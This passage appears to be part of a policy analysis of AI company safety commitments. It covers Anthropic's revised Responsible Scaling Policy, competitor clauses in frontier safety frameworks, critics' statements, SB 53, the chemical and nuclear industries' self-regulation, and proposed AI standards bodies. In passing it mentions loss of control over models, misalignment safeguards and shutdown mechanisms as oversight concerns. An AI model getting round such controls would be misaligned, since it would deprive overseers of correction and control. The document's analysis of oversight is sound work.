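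In the first version of its policy, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting governments. Its example was a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. In October 2024 the company widened the exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

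In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally. It now says it will consider delaying development if it is in the lead and judges that continuing would materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. It also promised to publish risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it recommends to the industry.

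Some of these new promises are easy to check, since anyone can see whether a risk report appears within six months. The promise to "consider" a delay is much weaker, because Anthropic can keep it by discussing a delay and deciding against one. The recommendations to the industry might become a shared standard, but until other companies or a government adopt them, critics cannot accuse anyone of breaking them.

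### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' answer

Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker protections could set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", and he denied that the company had reversed course.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said that a model crossing certain thresholds would have forced a commercially devastating slowdown, which created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But in the same month that it changed the policy, Anthropic was relying partly on a survey of its own staff to judge Claude Opus 4.6, and such pressure could easily influence a survey. A strict promise may therefore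 make a company's assessments less honest if the company judges its own compliance.

The critics quoted by Exame objected that the change made any slowdown depend on Anthropic's place in the race. Hermle and Leicht had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected instead that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" and had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the errors and misuse of existing chatbots, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

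Kaplan's argument is strongest if rivals are close behind and careless, because a pause would then end Anthropic's lead without making the world much safer. But Anthropic could have foreseen this in 2023, and a promise to pause is useful only if it holds when competitors do not pause. Karnofsky's argument also supports a different remedy, keeping the threshold but letting someone else decide whether a model has crossed it.

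Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer would lose 100 units of value by pausing, 120 in reputation by breaking its promise to pause, and only 30 by rewriting the promise beforehand. The developer would rewrite the promise, even if critics doubled the penalty for breaking it. To prevent this, critics would have to punish the rewriting. But if they punished every change equally, companies could not replace tests that had turned out to be useless without being punished too.

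Investors evidently did not punish this change. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $380 billion in the month it published version 3, and at $965 billion in May. It does not claim that the change in policy was caused by the higher valuation. It finds Kaplan's logic sound and considers this worrying, because it means the strongest promise in the industry disappeared without anyone having to lie.

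### Promises that depend on competitors

Other companies tie their safeguards to their rivals' behaviour too. Williams and colleagues, at the research group GovAI, found that six companies' frameworks explicitly or implicitly allow this through clauses on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. The table shows the frameworks as of October 2025, before Anthropic's version 3.

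| Company | What its framework said |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. It would then press for US regulation. |
| OpenAI | It might adjust its safeguards if another developer had a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. It would say so publicly and stay more protective than that developer. |
| Google DeepMind | It might adjust its security if similar public models had weaker security. |
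| Meta | A model was "critical" only if a particular threat would not occur without it. |
| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to existing tools, including models that anyone could download. |
| Amazon | It asked whether a model gave a material advantage over public research and existing tools. |

The reasoning behind the clauses is that if a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere, strict safeguards on one more model do little good. Strict safeguards can also be slow and expensive, although no company gave this as a reason for its clause.

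To use such a clause properly, a company has to establish that the rival's model has the dangerous capability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues think a company could easily get each of these wrong. Developers struggle to measure the capabilities of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether the model definitely needed the stricter protections it had applied. Rivals may also keep some of their safeguards secret, so a company might wrongly conclude that they have none.

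Even a correct comparison can mislead, because some harms grow with the number of users. Suppose a developer with 5 million users releases a model that sometimes encourages suicide. If rivals with 500 million users then relax their safeguards to match, about a hundred times as many people are exposed to the danger. Williams and colleagues add that two models with slightly different abilities might be more dangerous together than either alone.

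One company's lapse may give several others a reason to lower their safeguards at once, or it may spread gradually, with each company accepting slightly more risk than the last. If five companies in turn each raise the accepted risk by 5%, the fifth accepts about 28% more risk than the original level.

OpenAI's conditions would limit this. A company that always stays more protective than the careless developer cannot lower its safeguards to that developer's level, and if it announces the change, critics at least hear about it. But OpenAI would still have to judge a rival's safeguards from outside.

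Competitor clauses also weaken company promises as a substitute for a shared standard, because they make a promise depend on what rivals do. A company with such a clause can answer critics by pointing to a rival's conduct.

### Whether it pays to promise nothing

If critics punish only broken promises, a developer can avoid criticism by promising nothing. xAI did not sign the White House commitments, so Wang and colleagues did not score it, while Apple, which did sign, got 13%.

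Suppose a promise earns a developer 20 units of goodwill from customers and recruits, and there is a 30% chance that the developer will later break it. If criticism after a broken promise removes only those 20 units, the promise is worth 14 on average, before subtracting what the developer spends on keeping it. If criticism removes 100 units, the promise is worth −10 on average, and the developer would do better not to make it. The effect of criticism on other companies therefore depends on how much goodwill it removes compared with what the promise earned.

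In *Anthropic delenda est*, Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, answers people who ask why she attacks Anthropic when other AI companies may be worse. She argues that Anthropic does the same harm as its rivals by trying to build superintelligence, and additional harm by making people believe that superintelligence can be built safely as long as Anthropic builds it. On this view, Anthropic has earned its goodwill under false pretences, and critics are right to take it away.

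### The MisAnthropic statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, Elmore and at least 79 other people put a similar argument to investors in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. In its preamble, they acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are also racing to build superintelligence, but say that Anthropic "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and that it profits from that reputation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

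The signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. They made four charges:

- Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, but races to build it first.
- It uses "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public.
- It has "quietly weakened its safety pledges".
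- It has lobbied for regulation that serves its own interests.

There is good evidence that Anthropic was working towards AI that helps build its successors. Mint reports that the company described a "virtuous cycle" in its share filing, in which each version of Claude can help build the next. Whether this amounts to racing recklessly depends on what pace would be safe, which nobody has specified.

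The charge that pledges were quietly weakened is partly right. Anthropic did weaken its promise to pause, but it published the revised policy and Kaplan discussed it with a national magazine, so that change is hard to describe as quiet.

Anthropic's lobbying record is mixed. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that released the statement, says Anthropic resisted several bills, including SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to Exame, Anthropic proposed changes to that bill and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not formally support it. In 2025, Anthropic publicly supported SB 53. The Center replies that Anthropic supports rules it can already meet and resists those that would limit its plans.

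### Many critics without a common demand

The signatories disagreed about what Anthropic should do instead. Tegmark wants AI development to slow down. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, leads a movement that wants it to go faster, and he worries that Anthropic will use regulation to impose safety requirements on everyone else. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, observes that the statement was vague enough for almost anyone to sign, and Exame notes that it contained no specific request to investors. If Anthropic restored its promise to pause, it might satisfy some signatories but would not address Verdon's complaint.

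Some signatories may have had other motives. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, although he left in 2025. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, was an adviser to xAI when he defended its testing of Grok 4.

People who stayed silent may have had motives too. Hendrycks wrote that "numerous AI safety groups" privately agreed with the statement but felt they could not sign without risking relationships or future funding. Nobody can check this without knowing which groups he meant. If he is right, Anthropic's reputation among safety groups protects it from criticism by some of the people best able to judge it. Nathan Lambert, who advocates models that anyone can download, thought Anthropic was seeking power but did not sign because he found the statement's tone too strong.

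Anthropic did not immediately respond to a newspaper's request for comment, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Responding to a similar accusation after Jacob Coxon's resignation earlier in the year, a spokesperson said that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks of AI. The company also cited its Responsible Scaling Policy, as City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports. Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei spoke of "very real risks" at the listing and said that the aim was to make the industry better whether or not Anthropic was winning.

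### Anthropic's first day of trading

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its public offering and $26 billion from a private sale of shares, which together made the deal the largest listing on record. It sold the publicly offered shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed earlier that month. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). That was 17% above the offer price but about 13% below the opening price.

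The statement clearly did not stop investors from buying. But the 17% rise does not prove that the criticism had no effect, nor does the later fall prove that it worked.

Anthropic's shares had never traded publicly, so economists had no normal pattern to compare the first day with. The rise above the offer price depends partly on how cautiously the company and its banks set that price. They set it on the same day the critics published their statement. Investors had also known about the change to the Responsible Scaling Policy for nine months.

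Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls* reports that the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.25% that day, and that the economist Mohamed El-Erian suggested investors were selling other shares to pay for Anthropic's. If he was right, the size of the offering affected the index that an economist would use for comparison.

Investors might even value the conduct that the critics condemned. A developer that will not pause alone is less likely to lose sales to its rivals, so a shareholder who believed everything said about the weakened pledge could reasonably have bought more shares. The statement might instead influence recruits or officials, whose reactions would take longer to affect profits. A researcher could test for an effect on recruits by checking whether candidates turned down more of Anthropic's job offers after the statement than before.

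### Laws that hold companies to their own words

Some laws punish a company when its conduct does not match its statements. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, so the Commission can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It does not need a standard for AI safety to do this. If a developer falsely says that it tested a model for dangerous capabilities, the Commission has to show that the claim was misleading and important to customers, but not how much testing would have been enough.

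Legal action over deceptive claims works better against statements of fact than against branding. "We ran these tests" is either true or false, but a regulator would struggle to disprove "we are a responsible company". A promise that a company sincerely made and later openly withdrew is not obviously deceptive either. Anthropic would be at greater legal risk if it had kept advertising a promise to pause after dropping it. Anyone bringing a legal case over "safety branding" would have to identify a specific misleading claim that mattered to customers.

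California's SB 53 addresses safety promises more directly by requiring large developers to comply with their own safety frameworks. It also forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about how they are carrying out those frameworks. A developer can still weaken its promises, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of making a material change.

A developer can dispute the meaning of its own framework, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, soon after the law took effect. OpenAI classified the model as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment under the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. But it called the wording "ambiguous"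 and said these safeguards were meant only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

If they are right, and if this was the framework OpenAI had published to comply with SB 53, the release may have broken the law as well as the company's promise. Gallagher does not make that claim, and a court might accept OpenAI's reading. The Midas Project is also not neutral, since its founder signed the MisAnthropic statement. Still, the case would depend on what OpenAI had written and done, so the state could bring it without first establishing how much protection such a model needs.

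The law may also encourage developers to promise less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher calls this document much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with several levels of risk but no binding safeguards. Anthropic kept its more detailed promises in the voluntary policy, so a few weeks later it could drop its promise to pause without changing the document it had written for the state. Large developers in California can no longer avoid criticism by publishing no framework, but they have a reason to leave their most demanding promises out of the framework the state can enforce.

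## What standards bodies add

A developer that writes its own safety framework can weaken it, as Anthropic did, or interpret it generously, as OpenAI did. A standards body limits that freedom by writing common requirements for an industry. It may also check whether companies meet them and discipline those that don't.

Two American industries set up this kind of system after disasters. Chemical companies wrote detailed codes but at first did not require outside checks on whether members followed them. Nuclear operators let inspectors into their plants and compared the results in front of their assembled chief executives.

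### The functions of a standards body

A standards body can do five things, and peer pressure does not always need all of them.

| Function | What it adds to peer pressure | When pressure can work without it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing requirements | Companies and critics know what counts as a breach | The breach is obvious, or one critic can impose its own rule, as Google did with software flaws |
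| Inspecting | Someone sees conduct that outsiders can't | Anyone can see the conduct, such as a missing system card |
| Certifying | Customers and officials get a verdict they can use without understanding the tests | The audience can judge the inspectors' findings itself |
| Publishing results | More people can react | The people who matter hear the results in private |
| Expelling members | A company loses whatever membership brought it | Critics can impose a large enough loss in other ways |

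A written requirement gives members the common classification that the buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model needed. But those buyers could see every delivery, whereas critics may not see whether a developer has run a required safety test. Suppose the test costs a developer 15, and a developer accused of skipping it loses 100. If critics catch 10% of the developers that skip the test and wrongly accuse 5% of those that run it, running it avoids an expected loss of only 5. If inspectors raise the share caught to 60%, running it avoids an expected loss of 55. The requirement is the same in both cases, but the developer is better off obeying it only in the second, where the loss avoided exceeds the cost of the test.

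When outsiders cannot see a developer's conduct, peer pressure needs a requirement, an inspector and a way to get the inspection results to people who can penalize the developer. Certification makes the results easier to use. Expulsion helps only if customers, insurers or officials care about membership.

One organisation can write assessment criteria and another can check whether companies meet them. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing AI models, infrastructure and applications. Third parties would then do the checking.

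### Why one company's accident harms the others

Companies have a selfish reason to pay for such a body, because they share a reputation. Most people cannot tell a careful chemical plant from a careless one, so an accident at one plant makes them fear the others, and officials may respond with rules that bind every company. Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett (2002) call this a "reputation commons", comparing it to a common pasture that one farmer can ruin for everyone.

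An invented example shows why this leads to peer pressure. Suppose an accident at one of ten companies would cost it 100 and cost each of the other nine 20. A precaution costs 10 and lowers the chance of an accident by 5 percentage points. The precaution would save the company only 5 on average, so the company doesn't take it. But the other companies would save 9 between them, so they have a reason to press it to take the precaution.

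In June 2026 the US government forced the shutdown of Anthropic's model Fable 5. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes how leading developers backed a plan for a standards body a month later, after seeing that Washington could shut down the most powerful models overnight.

AI developers also compete, so one may gain customers when a rival's model deletes someone's files. It loses from a rival's accident only if the accident is bad enough to frighten people away from AI in general or bring restrictions on the whole industry. Shared reputation should therefore give developers more reason to police one another's catastrophic risks than their everyday failures. Customers mostly punish everyday failures, so pressure from customers and pressure from other developers might complement each other.

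### Responsible Care's codes without outside checks

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Canada's chemical trade association started a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care the following year. The American association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988 and made participation a condition of membership.

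The American programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices on subjects such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and transporting chemicals. It was far more detailed than the commitments AI developers made in Seoul. But members assessed their own progress, and the association did not require outside checks.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used data from a federal register in which factories report their toxic chemical releases, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

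The companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and more polluting than others in their sector. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members, and the association had not expelled any of them for failing to comply. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work it requires.

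Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (*Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, 2013) studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Polluting companies were more likely to join the self-regulation programme, so simply comparing members with non-members could make the programme look responsible for pollution that its members would have produced anyway. After adjusting for this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference is equivalent to between three and four years of that decline.

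However, in a companion study also published in 2013, the same two economists estimated that Responsible Care reduced industrial accidents by about 3 per 100 plants a year, or roughly 69%. One explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and draws public attention, whereas neighbours rarely notice a gradual release of chemicals. If so, a written code may be enough when failures are public and costly to the company.

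Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others, and that this effect weakened after the programme began. Investors may have been right to be reassured about accidents. But if the pollution studies are correct, the programme also made the industry look better on pollution, which its members were handling worse. A code without checks can therefore weaken reputational pressure by persuading people that someone is already dealing with the problem.

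In the mid-2000s the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began requiring independent auditors to certify members' management systems, so members were no longer the only judges of whether they had carried out the programme. Both pollution studies use data from before this change, so they cannot show whether it worked. The auditors check management practices, such as setting goals, assigning responsibility and correcting problems, so a company could pass while releasing more pollution than its competitors. An auditor might likewise confirm that an AI developer had followed its safety framework even if the framework's thresholds were far too lax.

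### How INPO inspected nuclear plants

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 threatened every American utility that operated a reactor. A presidential commission blamed poor training and management as well as faulty equipment, and urged the industry to set and police its own standards. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, and every company operating a nuclear plant joined.

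Joseph Rees describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title reflects the operators' view that another accident anywhere could put them all out of business. INPO sent teams of inspectors, including staff borrowed from other utilities, to spend about two weeks at each plant. They watched people work, interviewed them and wrote a report, and the utility had to say how it would fix the problems. INPO also gave each plant an overall rating.

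At an annual meeting, INPO's president showed the utilities' chief executives every plant's rating, by name. An executive with a bad rating had to sit among people whose businesses he was endangering and who knew enough about reactors to recognize excuses.

INPO did not publish the ratings. It gave some of its reports to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission on condition that they stay confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could withhold them from the public. Utilities could therefore be frank with INPO's inspectors, but people living near a plant could not tell whether other operators thought it was badly run.

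### Whether INPO's criteria came before its pressure

INPO's written criteria were broad when it began inspecting plants in 1980. Many of its early staff came from the US Navy's nuclear programme and brought a demanding idea of how to run a reactor. INPO then learned from its inspections what good and bad practice looked like in commercial plants, and it made its criteria more detailed. Comparing plants in front of the chief executives later became an important form of pressure, particularly under Zack Pate, who became INPO's president in 1984.

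A general standard therefore came before the pressure, and inspections supplied much of the detail. This is a middle position between the two views on whether standards have to come first. INPO shamed executives before it had a complete rulebook, but only over standards they had been given a chance to learn. Each inspection report listed what the utility should change before the next visit.

An AI standards body could start the same way, with broad criteria and confidential inspections, before it ranked anyone. It would have less to build on than INPO did, because the Navy had been running reactors safely for 25 years when INPO began. Nobody has run a superhuman AI system safely, so the first inspectors would know less about what to look for.

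### Peach Bottom

Peer pressure failed at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations criticised the plant repeatedly in the 1980s and took its concerns to the company's executives, with little result. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the company to shut down the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

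INPO then reviewed the company's recovery plan. In January 1988 Pate told the company's board that the plan was inadequate and that senior management was at fault. The chief executive and the president left soon afterwards, and the plant did not restart until 1989.

Philadelphia Electric knew INPO's criteria, had seen its inspectors' findings and faced criticism from people it could not dismiss as ignorant. None of this moved its executives until the regulator closed the plant. INPO's judgement then carried great weight, because the board needed to convince the regulator that the company had changed. Rees argues more generally that INPO's influence depended on the regulator's backing.

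The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, required members to belong to INPO and came to use INPO's ratings in setting premiums. A utility that INPO expelled would therefore have had trouble insuring its plant.

Safety improved a great deal in INPO's first decade. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so the improvement cannot be credited to INPO alone.

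American utilities at the time usually had a monopoly in their area, so a utility could lend an engineer to inspect another company's plant without losing customers to it. Elon Musk proposed in September 2026 that competing AI developers test one another's models before release, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Rivals would have the expertise, but each would be showing an unreleased product to a competitor that might gain from delaying it.

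### The Frontier Model Forum and the EU code

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for frontier AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. According to TechCentral, xAI was still the only major frontier developer outside it in July 2026.

The Forum publishes guidance on topics such as testing models and writing safety frameworks, and its members have agreed to share information about flaws and threats. This gives developers a common vocabulary. But the Forum does not publish inspections of its members or say which of them follow its guidance, so critics can't learn from it whether a company has fallen short. It resembles early Responsible Care, but its codes are less detailed.

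The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a regulator behind it. Its safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to assess four kinds of risk:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- help with cyberattacks; and
- harmful manipulation of people.

Under the code, developers must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model by the time they release it, use independent evaluators in many cases and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. The code therefore specifies much of what developers must do, when they must do it and what evidence they must provide. Each developer still defines how much risk is acceptable, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny.

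OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, but it can try to show compliance in another way. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking their duties under the Act. Most of what developers send the AI Office is confidential, so the code helps the regulator more than it helps critics at rival companies.

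### The White House accord

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It has four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended;
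- an internal team that checks whether these controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently; and
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is quite specific about who should do the checking inside each company, but much less specific about the standards they should check against. It sets no single testing method and no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories promised to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

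The companies added dates to their commitments when they met officials on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will aim for a board committee to review their compliance by the same day.

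If a company has named no auditor by January, critics can say that it missed its deadline. They will find it harder to object to a weak auditor or a low internal standard, since the company picks both. Under the accord, all six companies could therefore pass their audits while meeting different standards.

### The Paris call

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that led to another declaration, which the French presidency published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Sources disagree about who signed it. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies. She omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and adds the Japanese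 company Sakana AI. She also notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The signatories promised to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and testing tools. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format. Critics could then compare developers' results without first working out whether the tests were the same.

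Most of this has not been written yet. Developers' firmest promise is to build mechanisms for shutting down models they control, including during training and internal use. They promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the same sentence also contains the qualifier "as appropriate". The declaration sets no shared limit on risk, and the French group CeSIA complained that it lacked means of enforcement, Stanciuc reports.

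On 4 December, King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles to executives from several AI companies. The principles include shared responsibility for "foreseeable harms", but their backers did not design them to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the most ambitious plan, an American standards body, in July 2026. According to TechCentral, the industry would pay for the body, the government would back it, and independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. If the tests proved reliable, models would later have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Amodei had argued in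 June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

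*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration. According to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised Trump against a standards body. Meta later signed the White House accord, which is consistent with this position because the accord lets each company keep its own standards.

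Accounts of the Authority differ partly because the plan changed between July and September. Some also imply that it already exists, but all of them describe preparations, and there was no public report of a launch by early December 2026.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, has the fullest description of the Authority's planned work. The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit auditors. It would also spell out how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises. If it did this well, critics would no longer have to argue about what "adequate" meant in the Seoul promises.

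The companies had not decided who could join the Authority, whether it would test models itself, or how it would divide this work with CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Stan adds that nobody had set out its enforcement powers.

This last gap matters because the companies modelled their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokers. FINRA's power comes largely from the law. A federal agency approves its rules, and most brokerage firms must belong to it to do business with the public, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. A developer expelled from a purely private AI body could keep selling its models, unless customers or insurers insisted on membership.

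| Body or agreement | Who writes the detail | Who checks | What happens to a company that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | The Forum and its members | Nobody, publicly | No published penalty |
| EU code | Independent experts drafted it, but each developer defines acceptable risk | The AI Office, with outside evaluators in many cases | Possible fines under the AI Act |
| White House accord | Each company, so far | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | No stated penalty |
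| Paris call | Governments, researchers and developers, in future | National authorities and independent evaluators, on terms still to be agreed | No stated penalty |
| Standards Authority (planned) | The Authority | Outside testers and accredited auditors, and possibly the Authority itself | Undecided |

Of the five, only the EU code combines written requirements, an inspector and a regulator with penalties, the features that made INPO effective. It lacks INPO's peer pressure, since developers' executives do not meet to compare their results. The Standards Authority could add that pressure by grading its members, even in private.

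### Antitrust law

Competitors that agree on common rules may break antitrust law. A shared method for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks carries little risk, because it leaves companies free to compete. An agreement to release models more slowly is much riskier, because it resembles an agreement to restrict supply. A joint boycott of a developer that failed the tests could also be illegal.

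According to Fladgate, Federal Trade Commission chair Ferguson responded to Amodei's request for an antitrust exemption by warning that it might look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

He had precedents for his suspicion. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit learned that an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic conduit in its widely used electrical code. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost 394 to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the steel companies were not immune from antitrust liability. Their safety objections may have been sincere, but they had a financial interest in the result and had packed the meeting with their recruits.

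Standards bodies remain legal after the case, but it suggests that they are legally safer, and more trustworthy, if people without a stake in the outcome control the decisions. A 2004 American law reduces the damages a standards body may have to pay if it follows an open and balanced process, but it does not protect the participating companies. Government supervision would give more protection, which the companies lost when they decided to go ahead alone.

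Much of what developers must do to make peer pressure work is legally easier than agreeing to slow down. They could write common tests, accredit auditors and publish the results, and let each customer decide how to respond. This would not help much if the main danger is that the whole industry is moving too fast.

### Rules that favour large companies

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of using safety as a pretext to form a "cartel". According to The Straits Times, he agreed that AI needs guardrails and wrote that the dispute was about who drafts them, who has a say and who benefits. Cohere has its own interest in light rules, and it came last in Stelling and colleagues' assessment of safety frameworks. But it signed the Paris call, so it evidently accepts some common commitments when governments and smaller companies help write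 them.

Even rules written in good faith can favour large companies. A $20 million set of tests would cost a developer with sales of $20 billion 0.1% of its revenue, but would cost one with sales of $200 million 10%. Hassabis proposes exempting start-ups and academic systems, and giving open-source developers seats alongside the independent experts. TechCentral quotes his view that being classed as "frontier" would be a mark of prestige, which might make companies want to take part.

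The three companies' later plan is less reassuring because it could subject other developers to rules that their competitors wrote without them. Li reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably be left out of the first round of evaluations but could face the standards later if their models became capable enough. INPO avoided this problem because every operator belonged from the start.

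Leaving companies out also weakens peer pressure. Barak's and Marks's criticism of xAI had some force because other developers with different interests also published system cards. If three companies write a standard and then criticise a fourth for ignoring it, their audience may suspect they wrote it to criticise that company. A board with an independent majority would help, as long as the companies could not remove its members or cut its funding after an unwelcome decision.

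### Standards that arrive too late

Formal standards usually take years to write, and developers now release several models in that time. European standards organisations missed their 2025 deadline for the standards meant to support the AI Act. A test can also stop being useful before anyone adopts it, as Anthropic found with its tests of AI research ability.

INPO's experience suggests a faster way to set standards. It could revise its criteria after each round of inspections because it did not need a legislature or an international committee to approve every change. The UK's AI Security Institute is trying something similar. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working out best practice with developers now, which could inform formal standards later, but does not seek to make the practices mandatory. Standards for record-keeping, access and incident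 reports should last longer than a list of particular tests because they do not depend on what the newest model can do.

Having too many standards is also a risk. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* lists efforts by the G7, the EU, the United States and the United Nations, and calls the result "a cacophony". A developer criticised under one set of principles can point to another that it satisfies, much as He Jiankui cited the guidance that suited him. The Paris signatories promised to build on existing frameworks. This might reduce the problem if they agree on which ones.

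### Chinese and open-weight developers

A standards body started by three American companies has no authority over developers in China. Hassabis wants his standards to cover every frontier model from any country, but TechCentral observes that he has not explained how an American body would make companies such as DeepSeek submit their models. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access instead of technical barriers, so his company may reject the body's purpose as well as its authority.

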